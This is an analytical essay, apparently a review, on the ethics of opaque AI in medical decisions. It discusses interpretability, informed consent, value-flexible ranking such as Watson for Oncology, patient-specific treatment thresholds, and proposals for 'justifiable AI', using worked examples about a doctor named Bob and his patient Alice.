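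### Correcting the system and learning from it

Lim and colleagues ask how visible reasons help the doctor, setting aside what doctors owe their patients. They call the benefit "critical engagement", meaning that she can assess the system's reasons as she would a colleague's and use them to decide whether to change her mind.

In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another. She examines the model's reasoning and finds that it relied partly on the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. They also imagine the opposite outcome, in which a very accurate model has made a rare mistake by linking a condition to the patient's ethnicity, and the doctor spots it.

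In both versions, the doctor starts out knowing that the model used ethnicity, but not whether it had detected a real genetic risk or a false association. She has to look elsewhere to find out, so the explanation is valuable only if she has the time and knowledge to follow it up. Trials have had mixed results on how well doctors do this. Lim and colleagues concede that the patient in the first version would have done just as well if the doctor had deferred to an opaque model with the same recommendation. With the explanation, though, the doctor also learns about the genetic risk and can look for it in later patients.

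Researchers can learn in the same way. Lim and colleagues cite work on a model that predicted outcomes for patients in cardiac arrest, some of them on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. The model linked the outcome to creatinine, a waste product measured to check the kidneys. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding which patients to put on the machine.

A doctor who disagrees with a very reliable model but can't see its reasons faces a dilemma. If she keeps to her own view, she knowingly does what is probably worse for the patient. If she defers, she acts against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a loss of integrity. They take this idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that requiring people to act against their convictions alienates them from their own actions. The loss seems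 smaller if the doctor is convinced that her patients do best when she follows the model, because she is then acting on her own conviction. Similarly, a general practitioner doesn't usually feel alienated from her work when she accepts a specialist's reading of a scan.

A doctor might also be tempted to invent a reason for the model's output, deceiving both herself and her patient. Ankolekar (2026) raises the related problem that a clinician who has already deferred to the AI may give an explanation that only repeats its conclusion in her own words. A patient who hears a fluent account of why palliative care is best cannot tell whether Bob would have given it before he saw the output.

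Lim and colleagues think transparency has a benefit that hospitals should weigh against others, including accuracy. They don't think it is necessary for using AI in medicine, or that a transparent system is always the better choice. The benefit requires either an interpretable model or a high-fidelity post-hoc explanation, and they accept that such explanations may be impossible for the opaque models most worth using. The reasons must also make sense to a doctor with no training in computing. In an emergency, the harm from taking time to consider them may outweigh the benefit.

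### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

How much a hospital gives up by requiring reasons that doctors can examine depends on whether a more accurate system makes patients healthier and whether the most accurate system has to be opaque.

London called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be lethal, because a system helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they are experts in the task, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque.

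Doctors could make more correct choices with a less accurate system if they follow it more often. In an invented example, doctors working alone choose the right treatment for 80 patients in 100. An opaque system would be right for 90, but doctors follow it in only three out of ten disagreements. An interpretable system would be right for 88, and doctors follow it in eight out of ten disagreements. If doctors are no better than chance at choosing when to defer, they get 83 patients right with the opaque system and about 86 with the interpretable one.

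Hatherley and colleagues present this as something that can happen, and it requires the systems to differ little in accuracy but a lot in how much doctors use them. The argument also applies better to a hospital choosing a system than to a doctor using one, because a doctor like Bob can't justify ignoring a more accurate algorithm by saying that doctors tend to ignore such algorithms. The studies in his case also compared medical outcomes and not just the accuracy of the outputs, which already answers part of the objection.

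Rudin disputes the other assumption, that the best system must be opaque. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful items, there is usually no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She adds that interpretable models can even be more accurate, because an analyst who can see how a model works can find faults in the data and fix them in the next version. Hatherley and colleagues report that a later article by Rudin and Radin listed healthcare studies in which interpretable models performed about as well as opaque ones, and others in which researchers made image-recognition networks more interpretable with no significant loss of accuracy. Rudin would bar opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless their makers had shown that no interpretable model could match them.

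The evidence since then has not settled the matter. Lim and colleagues cite the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction, which researchers evaluated in 2024, as an interpretable model that gives very good results. But it uses the kind of data where Rudin's case was already strongest, so its success doesn't show that interpretable models can match opaque ones at reading scans. Lim and colleagues themselves say it is still unclear whether designers can make systems both intelligible and effective.

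Rudin's rule seems reasonable for Bob's hospital. Bob types Alice's details into the algorithm, so it probably uses facts such as her age and the stage of her cancer. Before buying an opaque system, the hospital should have asked whether anyone had tried a simple one. If a simple one had done clearly worse, the conflict that Bjerring and Busch describe would remain.

### What informed consent requires

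The main reply to Bjerring and Busch is that a doctor may have to align with an opaque system, but her patient can still make an informed choice. Kawamleh (2023), whom Lim and colleagues cite as taking this side, argues that using an opaque system does not breach existing legal standards for informed consent. Broadly, those standards require a doctor to tell her patient what a treatment involves, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Mary's doctor can do this without knowing how the network ranked Mary's treatments.

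Kawamleh also extends the point about opaque human experts to consent. An eye specialist who can't list what she noticed in a damaged retina can still obtain her patient's valid consent to treatment. If the law doesn't require doctors to be explainable, it is hard to see why it should require this of machines. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that an unexplained AI diagnosis is no more of an obstacle to consent than the diagnosis of an idiopathic condition, which doctors can identify but whose cause nobody knows.

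This convincingly answers the claim that opaque systems make legally valid consent impossible, but it is less convincing against Bjerring and Busch. Kawamleh assumes that existing legal requirements protect patients well enough, while the ideal of shared deliberation requires more than the law does. Mary could sign a valid consent form and still not understand why her preferred treatment scored so low. Kawamleh's argument also does not affect Chan's claim that explanations help patients persevere with treatment, or the benefit to the doctor that Lim and colleagues describe, since neither depends on what makes consent valid.

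The comparison with human experts also works better for diagnoses than for recommendations. The eye specialist may be unable to say how she recognised the damage, but if she advises against surgery, she can usually explain which considerations she weighed against each other. Bob can't do this for the algorithm's advice. He could explain the risks and benefits of palliative care and chemotherapy, and obtain Alice's valid consent to palliative care, without either of them noticing that the algorithm had given no weight to the date of the birth.

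## The case for requiring an objective that fits the patient's values

Even if Bob could read and agree with every step of his algorithm's reasoning, the recommendation would still give no weight to the birth of Alice's granddaughter. Some writers think this is the main fault in Bob's system, and that transparency would reveal it without fixing it.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made the argument about a real product, Watson for Oncology. She objected that Watson ranked treatments by the same values for every patient, although patients want different things from treatment. She also objected that nothing prompted doctors or patients to notice that the ranking contained a value judgement, so they could easily mistake it for the right answer, worked out by a computer. She feared that medicine would slip back into paternalism, with software instead of doctors deciding what is best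 for patients.

### How Watson ranked treatments

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The software took details such as the patient's age, cancer stage and other illnesses from her medical record, and her doctor checked them and added anything missing. Watson combined these details with its training by the specialists and material from more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks, then listed treatments in green, amber and red groups. Doctors could open the studies behind each treatment and see its side effects, so they had more information than Bob has.

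Watson ranked the treatments by disease-free survival, which McDougall interprets as a commitment to making patients live as long as possible. But disease-free survival usually means the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, so a treatment can rank highly by delaying a relapse without lengthening anyone's life. A patient who cared only about living longer might therefore have wanted a different ranking, as might one who cared mostly about comfort.

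Watson also had to weigh studies against each other. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, describe a pilot at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, where oncologists compared Watson's advice on 31 cases with their own. About a third of the recommendations matched Danish practice, about a third were somewhat similar, and the rest were completely different. The oncologists and IBM's staff attributed the differences mainly to Watson's reliance on American guidelines and studies, and the Danish doctors considered many of those studies biased. Watson provided links to the studies but didn't show how it scored them.

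Watson's ranking depended on two separate judgments: which studies to believe and what a patient should want. A Danish doctor who saw an unexpected treatment at the top couldn't tell whether Watson had weighted the evidence differently from her or had ranked treatments by a goal her patient didn't share.

IBM promoted Watson by publicising how often it agreed with local doctors. In one Indian study the rate for lung cancer was 96.4%. But *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) points out that IBM funded that study, and that it counted a match whenever the doctors' choice appeared in either Watson's green or amber group. Several South Korean hospitals found agreement of only about 40% and showed little interest in adopting the system. Even high agreement would not answer McDougall's complaint, because if Watson and a panel of oncologists both put survival ahead of comfort,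 they would agree even when the patient wanted comfort.

### Value-flexible AI and its critics

McDougall proposes value-flexible AI, which takes the individual patient's values as an input and uses them to rank treatments. Designers already practise "value sensitive design", but she thinks they mostly build in values that a whole community shares, which doesn't help when two patients with the same cancer want different things. Her precedent is an urban planning simulation. Its designers knew that its users disagreed strongly, so they favoured nobody's values in advance and let each group state its own values and judge the plans by them.

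McDougall argues that the patient's values should determine how treatments are ranked. She anticipates that IBM could say doctor and patient were always free to discuss those values once they had the list, and rejects this reply because the values would then come in only as a reaction to a finished ranking. Her objection is about the patient's standing in the decision, but there is also a practical problem. If Alice sees palliative care ranked first and chemotherapy second, she can't work out how she would rank them herself, because the list doesn't show how far apart they are or on which outcomes they differ.

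McDougall also thinks value-flexible AI could improve on ordinary practice, where few doctors consistently try to involve patients in decisions. A system that couldn't produce a ranking until someone entered the patient's goals would at least make the doctor ask about them.

One of Di Nucci's three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. He argues that Watson is at best machine learning, and that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. The objection hardly affects her argument, because a ranking by survival leaves out a patient's wish for comfort whatever we call the software.

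He also accuses her of underestimating personalised medicine. He argues that machine learning can handle far more differences between patients than an overworked oncologist can, so systems like Watson should be good at taking personal values into account, even if one version of one product did not. McDougall could accept nearly all of this, since his point is essentially that value-flexible AI is feasible. But he doesn't address how the system would learn what a patient values. Unlike her test results, Alice's wish to meet her granddaughter probably isn't in her medical record, and more computing power won't reveal it unless someone asks her.

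Di Nucci's best objection is that Watson gives advice and doesn't make decisions. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to involve patients in the decision, but not in assembling the evidence for it. He adds that doctors should always have worried that their advice might steer patients, so McDougall is blaming technology for an old problem.

The distinction between advice and decisions works well for a prediction but less well for a ranking, which already contains a judgement about which outcomes matter. In their later chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues themselves observe that Watson supports doctors partly by proposing its own solution to the problem the doctors are trying to solve. Doctors can therefore give it very little influence, almost complete control, or something in between.

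Di Nucci ends by worrying that including the patient's point of view in Watson's calculations could make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is in tension with his claim that Watson is well placed to include it, but the worry is a good one. If a value-flexible system recommended chemotherapy for Alice, Bob would want to know whether the treatment was medically promising or whether the system had just given great weight to her wish to live until the birth. Designers could address this by having the system report its medical estimates first, then apply her values to them in a separate step that Bob could see.

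In her published reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall denies that she was predicting a technological apocalypse. She thinks systems like Watson bring opportunities for shared decision-making as well as risks.

The exchange didn't establish whether using Watson made patients' decisions any less their own. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) proposed a way to find out, starting from the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy. Pugh separates a person's ability to decide rationally from her ability to act on her decision. Debrabander and Mertes suggest that how Watson presents its results may affect the ability to decide, and that how it produces knowledge may affect the ability to act.

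Debrabander and Mertes propose measuring value-congruence, a concept from research on the decision aids that help patients choose a treatment. Roughly, it is the degree to which a patient's choice matches her values. A hospital could ask cancer patients how they weigh comfort against survival, have half of the doctors use Watson, and compare how often each group's patients chose treatments that fitted their answers. If Di Nucci is right that Watson merely advises, the patients whose doctors used it should do no worse on this measure. The hospital would have to ask its questions before anyone saw a ranking, because a patient who has just learned that Watson ranks chemotherapy first may adjust what she says she wants. The proposal made the dispute testable but did not settle it, because Debrabander and Mertes report no data of their own.

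### Thresholds built into diagnostic systems

McDougall wrote about treatment recommendations, but a diagnostic system raises the same problem if it turns a probability into advice. In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the biomedical engineer Abhinav Jha discussed systems that read mammograms. Many of these systems estimate the probability of cancer. Their makers can show the doctor this figure, or hide it and have the software recommend recalling the patient whenever the probability exceeds a fixed level. Birch and colleagues object to the fixed level because lowering it produces more false alarms, raising it misses more cancers, and patients disagree about which is worse.

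The probability above which a particular patient should agree to act is her treatment threshold, and a short calculation shows how it depends on her values. Take a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy, and let p be the probability that she has cancer. Let B be the benefit of the biopsy if she does have cancer, and H the harm of the biopsy if she doesn't, both measured by how much they matter to her. The biopsy has a probability p of gaining her B and a probability 1 − p of costing her H, so on average it gains her

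pB − (1 − p)H.

She should have the biopsy if this is greater than zero, which means that pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Collecting the terms in p gives p(H + B) > H, so her threshold is

p* = H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. Suppose a scan shows an 8% chance of cancer, and two patients agree on every medical fact. The first thinks that catching a cancer would be 9 times as good as an unnecessary biopsy would be bad. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so she should decline the biopsy. The second dreads a missed cancer more, and her ratio is 19. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, so she should have the biopsy.

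If 100 patients with this scan result all had biopsies, doctors would find 8 cancers and perform 92 unnecessary biopsies on healthy people, or 11.5 for every cancer found. The patient with the 10% threshold would accept at most 9 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer, while the patient with the 5% threshold would accept up to 19.

Software with a built-in threshold of 10% would advise both of them against a biopsy. That is bad advice for the patient whose own threshold is 5%, as it would be whenever her probability of cancer fell between 5% and 10%. Making the software more accurate wouldn't help, since its 8% estimate was already correct. Telling her about the built-in threshold wouldn't be enough either, because she would learn only that her chance of cancer was below 10%, and she needs to know whether it is above 5%.

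If the software shows the patient its 8% estimate, and that estimate is calibrated, she can weigh the two errors herself and apply her own threshold, even if nobody can explain how the software arrived at the figure. A recommendation alone doesn't leave that choice to her.

"Calibrated" means that among patients given a figure of 8%, about 8 in 100 have cancer. If the true rate were 3%, both patients should decline, and the 8% figure would mislead one of them. Birch and colleagues suggest reporting a range when the training data were scarce or unrepresentative. Reporting a range is more honest but not always more useful, because a range of 4% to 12% includes both patients' thresholds, so neither could tell from it whether to decline.

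Even a numerical estimate can depend on value judgements that the patient didn't make. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple equation for estimating kidney function. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to bring estimates closer to measured kidney function, but critics argued that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for transplants, and a national task force recommended an equation without it. Somebody had to decide how to balance accuracy against equity before any patient received a result, and a patient can't reverse that decision by choosing her own threshold for acting on the result.

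### Finding out what the patient wants

Birch and colleagues accept two designs. In one, the software reports a probability and the doctor applies the patient's threshold to it. In the other, the software uses the patient's attitudes to make a recommendation, which the doctor can overrule. They are wary of leaving the doctor out, even when the software has been given the patient's attitudes, because patients don't seem ready for it. When they surveyed American patient-advocacy groups, most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader. Most also disliked the idea that someone might hide the uncertainty in their scans from them, or manage it without regard to their preferences.

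Both designs require someone to find out the patient's values. Creel told Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) that some patients care most about avoiding a missed disease, while others care most about staying out of hospital. She and her co-authors suggest a questionnaire like the ones investors fill in about financial risk. It might ask whether a patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a dangerous one. They admit that the wording could sway the answers, and that many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Some patients will have no preference, so the software would need a default threshold, and its makers would again be choosing for them.

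Yu and colleagues describe more exact methods that decision analysts use. In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble that would either give her the same number of years in normal health or kill her. If she finds the two equally attractive when the chance of normal health is 80%, her present state scores 0.8. In the time trade-off, she says how much of her remaining time she would give up to spend the rest in good health. Both methods can supply the quality scores that go into a QALY. Because interviewing each patient takes a long time, analysts commonly use scores from population surveys, which may not match a particular patient's.

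Using Alice's own scores would make Bob's algorithm fit her better, but not well enough. Suppose palliative care would give her an average of five months at a quality of 0.7, or 3.5 quality-adjusted months, and chemotherapy would give her six months at 0.5, or 3. An algorithm that maximises QALYs would recommend palliative care even if the quality scores were Alice's own. Now suppose her chance of living to see the birth is 30% with palliative care and 50% with chemotherapy. She most needs to know those two percentages, but the recommendation includes neither. So for a treatment decision, the equivalent of showing the patient the 8% is showing her how each option is likely to affect the outcomes she cares about.

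Large language models already offer a kind of value-flexibility. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a short 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone, telling it to take the role of his doctor, then his insurance company, then his parents. The model could adopt each perspective on the same medical facts. This is close to what McDougall wanted, except that whoever writes the instructions controls the values, and that could be the insurer. Without such instructions, the model defaults to the values it acquired in training. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues set out to measure these default values in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026). Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that designers could ever make value-flexibility complete.

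### Telling patients about built-in values

A hospital that already uses a system with a fixed objective could at least tell its patients what the objective is. Hatherley (2023) argued in *Data over dialogue* that doctors have a duty to disclose this. His main example is DreaMed Advisor Pro, which uses readings from glucose monitors and insulin pumps to recommend insulin doses for people with diabetes. Its objective is glycaemic control, meaning a blood-sugar level that prevents or delays damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But pursuing that objective can push blood sugar too low, which can make the patient ill or even kill her.

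Patients can reasonably disagree about this trade-off. Someone who lives alone and fears collapsing at night may accept a higher risk of eye damage in twenty years. If her doctor just passes on the recommended dose, she may never learn that there was a trade-off. Hatherley therefore concluded that informed consent requires doctors to tell patients that they used such a system and which values it contains.

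Hatherley didn't think disclosure would be sufficient. If the doctor explains the system's values only after presenting its recommendation, the patient is still reacting to a choice she had no part in, which was McDougall's complaint about Watson. Yet he was also unconvinced by value-flexible AI. Some researchers have suggested predicting patients' preferences from their social media, but preferences change, and old posts may be out of date. Patients might come to trust the software's account of their values over their own. Doctors might believe the software over the patient, or stop asking. These are serious objections to software that predicts what patients want, but weaker objections to a questionnaire, and weaker still to showing the patient a probability, though a busy doctor could use either as an excuse to skip the conversation.

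Hatherley preferred to change the order of the consultation. He used a model by Glyn Elwyn and colleagues in which the doctor explains that there is a choice to make, then describes the options in detail, and finally helps the patient decide. The doctor would hold back the system's recommendation until the last stage. Alice could then have told Bob about her granddaughter before hearing that an algorithm favoured palliative care. This would work even better if Bob waited to run the algorithm, since he can't forget a recommendation he has already seen.

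A year later, he had changed his mind about the duty to disclose. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) returns to DreaMed and points out that a textbook could favour glycaemic control in the same way, yet nobody thinks doctors must tell patients which textbooks have influenced them. He now holds that the threat to the patient's autonomy is negligible if the doctor knows which values the system contains and makes the decision with the patient. He also worries that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to escape blame for an unsuitable system by saying the patient had been warned.

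The textbook comparison seems right about what patients need. The person with diabetes needs to hear about the choice between protecting her eyes and avoiding low blood sugar, and the name of the software adds little. But the argument depends on the doctor knowing the system's values, which the makers don't always supply. Watson's users couldn't see how it scored the evidence, and a doctor who can't see her mammogram software's threshold can't tell her patient how it balances missed cancers against false alarms. So even if Hatherley is right that doctors have no duty to tell patients about the system, its makers would still have to disclose its values to doctors. Makers of a diagnostic system would also have to provide the probability, because a doctor who knows only that the threshold is 10% can't advise a patient whose own threshold is 5%.

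## The case for requiring a justification the patient can assess

If Bob told Alice that his algorithm maximises QALYs, she still wouldn't know whether palliative care was right for her. Muralidharan and colleagues think that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that patients are entitled to see for themselves that it does. They argue that revealing how an algorithm works would not be enough, and propose a kind of AI designed to help patients judge whether a decision fits their values.

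### Why the patient should be able to see the fit

The three authors distinguish three senses of "justification". Epistemic justification concerns beliefs. Bob's belief that palliative care will probably maximise Alice's QALYs is justified in this sense because it comes from a reliable method. Normative justification concerns whether a decision meets the right standard, which here means fitting Alice's values better than the alternatives do. Interpersonal justification is something people give each other, as Bob would if he offered Alice reasons she could assess. They grant that an algorithm may be reliable about the facts, so their argument concerns the normative and interpersonal kinds.

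Treatment should fit the patient's values partly because her priorities affect what benefits her. In one example, Hal and Sal both have cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them another six months, with a great deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and isn't waiting for anything, so chemotherapy would probably make the rest of his life worse. Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months, and Sal may think the suffering worthwhile if she can be there. Even a doctor who cared only about their well-being, and not about their autonomy, would need to know these priorities.

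This doesn't yet show that patients must understand why a treatment suits them. To show that, the authors imagine a doctor who asks his patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years and knows what she cares about. He is right about which treatment is best for her, and she has good reason to believe him. The authors still find him authoritarian because he treats the decision as his to make. They think he should have shown her how the treatment served her priorities, even if this gave her no new facts. Like Chan, they also think understanding helps patients keep to their treatment.

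### Machine paternalism

A doctor who follows an opaque system may overstep in the same way. Like McDougall, *Ethics of AI in Medicine* warns that AI could bring back paternalism, which it defines as acting in someone's best interests against her expressed preference. Bob isn't clearly paternalistic by that definition, because Alice can refuse his recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include a doctor who claims the authority to decide. Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, describes a "double paternalism" in which the doctor follows accurate advice he doesn't understand and the patient then follows the doctor.

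Muralidharan and colleagues argue that Bob would still risk acting paternalistically if he followed the system only when its objective agreed with his patient's values.

Suppose Bob rejects palliative care because QALYs don't account for the date of the birth. Alice may want to live until then only if chemotherapy causes no more than moderate discomfort, and the algorithm may have ranked chemotherapy low because patients like her suffer severely from it. Or chemotherapy may not keep her alive for six months, in which case even an algorithm trained to maximise length of life might have recommended palliative care. Either way, Bob would steer her away from the treatment she would choose if she knew the facts. If he instead followed a system whose objective matched her values, he might give her the right treatment, but she would be no better able to see why it was right than the patient whose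 doctor asked for her trust.

The paper concludes that knowing the training objective does not help Bob decide whether to defer, but these examples don't support so strong a claim. They do show that he shouldn't decide without Alice. He could tell her about the mismatch and ask how much pain she would accept to see the birth. That would use what he knows about the objective without taking the decision from her.

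### Too many questions or too few

The value-flexible AI that McDougall proposed would ask Alice about her values before ranking the treatments. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a short standard questionnaire would miss whatever is unusual about her, but one that covered everything relevant to her choice would be too long to use, and filling in forms already makes visits to the doctor unpleasant. Her answers could also go out of date. A patient who doesn't want six more months of suffering may change her mind on learning that her daughter is pregnant.

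Some values are easy to record. Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, consider a system that recommends a blood transfusion for anaemia, and point out that a Jehovah's Witness would want to know which values it had taken into account. Jehovah's Witnesses generally refuse transfusions whatever the medical benefit, so a single question would be enough to record this. Alice doesn't object to either treatment in itself, but her choice depends on what each would do to her and how likely that is. Preferences of this kind are much harder to record on a form.

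The dilemma is serious for a system that must rank treatments without further input from the patient. It largely disappears if the system supplies only facts, such as Alice's chance of living until the birth with each treatment, because she can then apply values that nobody thought to ask about. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that hospitals already use systems like Watson to make value-laden recommendations and are unlikely to stop, but this doesn't show that hospitals are right to do so. They add that somebody would still need to understand why a factual output was correct. They leave this point largely undeveloped, and it concerns the doctor's evidence more than the patient's values. So they haven't ruled out a system that supplies only facts, although doctors who receive a recommendation anyway will still need some way to assess it.

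### Hal and the badminton

Muralidharan and colleagues think greater transparency supplies the wrong kind of information. It shows how an algorithm reached its output, but the patient needs to know why the treatment is right for her. Lim and colleagues give an everyday example of this difference, in which you report a coworker for stealing office supplies because you dislike him. Your dislike explains why you reported him, but the report is justified because stealing is wrong.

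Suppose an opaque system recommends palliative care for Hal, and LIME shows that it gave a lot of weight to his playing badminton. Perhaps palliative care often maximised QALYs for the badminton players in the training data. Hal can't tell whether badminton is a sign of something important to his quality of life or whether the data are biased, for instance because researchers overvalued being able to play a favourite sport. Even if palliative care is better for him, and would be if he had never played, the explanation might lead him to dismiss the advice as absurd and choose chemotherapy, which would leave him worse off.

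Now suppose a different program gives Hal this explanation: chemotherapy causes tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and few people would tolerate this for six more months of life. Hal loves food and doesn't want to spend his last months unable to enjoy it. This gives him a good reason to accept palliative care, even though the program reached its recommendation in a different way.

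Lim and colleagues reply that the badminton could still be useful. Hal's doctor might guess that it stands for an active life and ask him about it, and they might discover preferences that neither had noticed. But the doctor wouldn't need LIME to ask Hal how he likes to live. A better reply is that Hal and his doctor don't know that palliative care is best for him, although the example stipulates it. If the recommendation depends on an accident in the training data, they have reason to doubt that the system's good record applies to him, and a separate argument for palliative care would not reveal this.

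Muralidharan and colleagues anticipate that patients might feel alienated from advice that a machine based on bad reasons. They answer that a Kantian and a utilitarian can reject each other's reasons for condemning slavery and still condemn it just as strongly. They conclude that Hal would be irrational to refuse a treatment he has good reason to want. They add that withholding irrelevant and distracting information from patients isn't paternalistic. That claim is hard to reconcile with their criticism of the doctor who asks for trust, since in both cases the doctor decides what the patient needs to hear.

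### How justifiable AI would work

The proposal, called justifiable AI, is a hypothetical system with two parts. The primary AI is opaque and recommends a treatment. The secondary AI, perhaps a large language model, takes that recommendation together with the patient's details, general medical knowledge and a rough outline of her values. It then writes one or more arguments for the recommendation and states which values a patient must hold for each argument to succeed. For example, a treatment that adds two months of life but causes some discomfort is worth having only for someone who cares more about the two months than about the discomfort. The doctor checks the medical claims, and the patient decides whether she holds the stated values.

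The secondary AI doesn't have to report how the primary AI reached its recommendation. The precedent is a program that identifies birds in photographs, which is also the model used in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, an earlier blog post by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu. When one algorithm labels a bird a Western Grebe, another adds that it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and red eyes. Anyone can check these features against the photograph, and they distinguish the grebe from similar birds such as the Laysan Albatross. But the first algorithm may have used different features to identify the bird.

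In Alice's case, the primary AI doesn't know about the birth and recommends palliative care. The secondary AI argues that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Bob confirms that this is medically plausible. Alice replies that six months is all she wants and that she will put up with the discomfort. Bob now sees that the argument fails for her, so they set the recommendation aside and she has chemotherapy. Alice recognised an assumption she didn't share when she saw it written down, so no questionnaire had to mention grandchildren.

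The same case shows a weakness in the design. As the paper acknowledges, the algorithm might recommend palliative care because even chemotherapy wouldn't keep Alice alive until the birth. Since the secondary AI doesn't have to find out whether this was the reason, it could give her the usual figure of six months. She would then reject the recommendation because of a figure that the primary AI's analysis contradicted, go through chemotherapy and die before the birth, even though everyone had understood her values.

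### Persuasive arguments for bad advice

A program that writes an argument for every recommendation will also write arguments for the bad ones. Lim and colleagues make this objection, although two of them, Schaefer and Savulescu, helped to develop the original proposal. They compare the secondary AI to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to justify all her decisions. Her patients would have no reason to trust her more, and might trust her less. Better language models could make the flaws in these arguments harder to spot, especially for patients and doctors who are under strain or already inclined to agree. Lim and colleagues quote the philosopher Uwe Peters, who warns that such systems would learn to produce explanations that people usually accept, and so seem more trustworthy than they are.

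The blog post suggests in reply that bad advice will tend to come with bad arguments. Take the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. If a second program had to give medical reasons for treating these patients less aggressively, a doctor would probably find them unconvincing and suspect that the network had gone wrong. Requiring reasons works when a recommendation contradicts something doctors know, but it wouldn't help Bob much, because a competent writer could make a respectable case for either of Alice's treatments.

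The objection is weaker against the part of the argument about values. However well the secondary AI writes, Alice can still say that she cares more about the birth than about comfort. She is much more vulnerable to a false claim about how long chemotherapy would keep her alive, which only Bob could catch. Requiring the secondary AI to argue for chemotherapy as well might help. If both arguments sounded equally good, Bob and Alice would know not to judge either by its fluency.

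Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also want justifications rather than explanations, but think that people should generally write them. They compare the task to an appeal, in which the judge examines the trial judge's stated reasons and investigates her real motives only in extreme cases such as bribery. They are sceptical of automating justification because facts alone, including facts about what most people prefer, cannot settle which values should take priority. They also warn that a justification can serve merely to placate the person who receives it.

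Their argument against automation counts against a program that decides what Alice ought to value. It has less force against one that sets out what she would have to value for palliative care to be the right choice, since she still does the moral reasoning herself. The comparison with appeals also supports justifiable AI less than it first appears to. A trial judge writes her own reasons, but the secondary AI is more like a clerk who drafts an opinion without asking the judge why she ruled as she did. The opinion might be sound, but it wouldn't help anyone assess how reliable the judge is.

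### What the system's accuracy contributes

If Bob and Alice accept or reject the recommendation based only on whether the argument convinces them, the primary AI's accuracy seems to play no part. Muralidharan and colleagues similarly object that doctors who assess an opaque system only by what they already know are in effect ignoring it. Lim and colleagues ask why a hospital wouldn't simply use a secondary AI as the primary one if it were both highly accurate and good at justifying decisions. The blog post raises the related worry that the best treatment may have no plausible justification in current medical knowledge. If so, a doctor who ignores the system whenever the argument is weak will sometimes choose a worse treatment.

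How much this matters depends on how well the arguments separate good advice from bad. In an invented example, a doctor and an AI system disagree about which of two treatments is better for each of 300 patients, all of whom want what the system was trained to optimise. The system is right for 200 patients and the doctor for the other 100. She follows the system's advice only when she finds the secondary AI's argument convincing.

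| Secondary AI | Convincing when the system is right | Convincing when the system is wrong | Patients who get the right treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing about almost everything | 190 of 200 | 95 of 100 | 195 |
| Slightly better at defending good advice | 120 of 200 | 40 of 100 | 180 |
| Much better at defending good advice | 180 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 250 |

If she followed the system every time, 200 patients would get the right treatment. The secondary AI in the top row is the rhetorician, and listening to it gains her nothing. The one in the middle row gives her some information, but she does worse if she lets it decide, because she rejects 80 good recommendations to avoid 60 bad ones. She should therefore follow the system even when the secondary AI's argument doesn't convince her. An unconvincing argument is a good enough reason to reject a recommendation only in the bottom row.

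The system's accuracy therefore still matters, as long as the doctor weighs a weak argument against the system's record. This fits the view of Babic and colleagues that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable. But Muralidharan and colleagues give no data on which row their proposed system would resemble, and a doctor would need to know this before she let its arguments outweigh a good record.

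The secondary AI may not work well as the primary one, because recognising a good argument for a treatment is often easier than thinking of the treatment. A system could therefore be good at setting out arguments and poor at finding the best option. According to the blog post, justifications also help beyond the choice of treatment, because a doctor who understands why a treatment suits her patient is better prepared if something unexpected happens, whereas a system that is accurate in familiar conditions may fail in unfamiliar ones.

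### Choosing to rely on the system

Alice might not want an argument, and might tell Bob that she would rather have whichever treatment the more accurate system recommends. Prince and Savulescu would let some patients make this choice. They regard the consent of their patient with chronic pelvic pain as informed, because she knows that nobody can explain the system's plan. They value reasons, but don't think an AI has to provide them. In another of their cases, an opaque system predicts a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months and advises beta blockers. The doctor supports this advice by pointing to the patient's jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing, and the patient considers the advice in light of her priorities.

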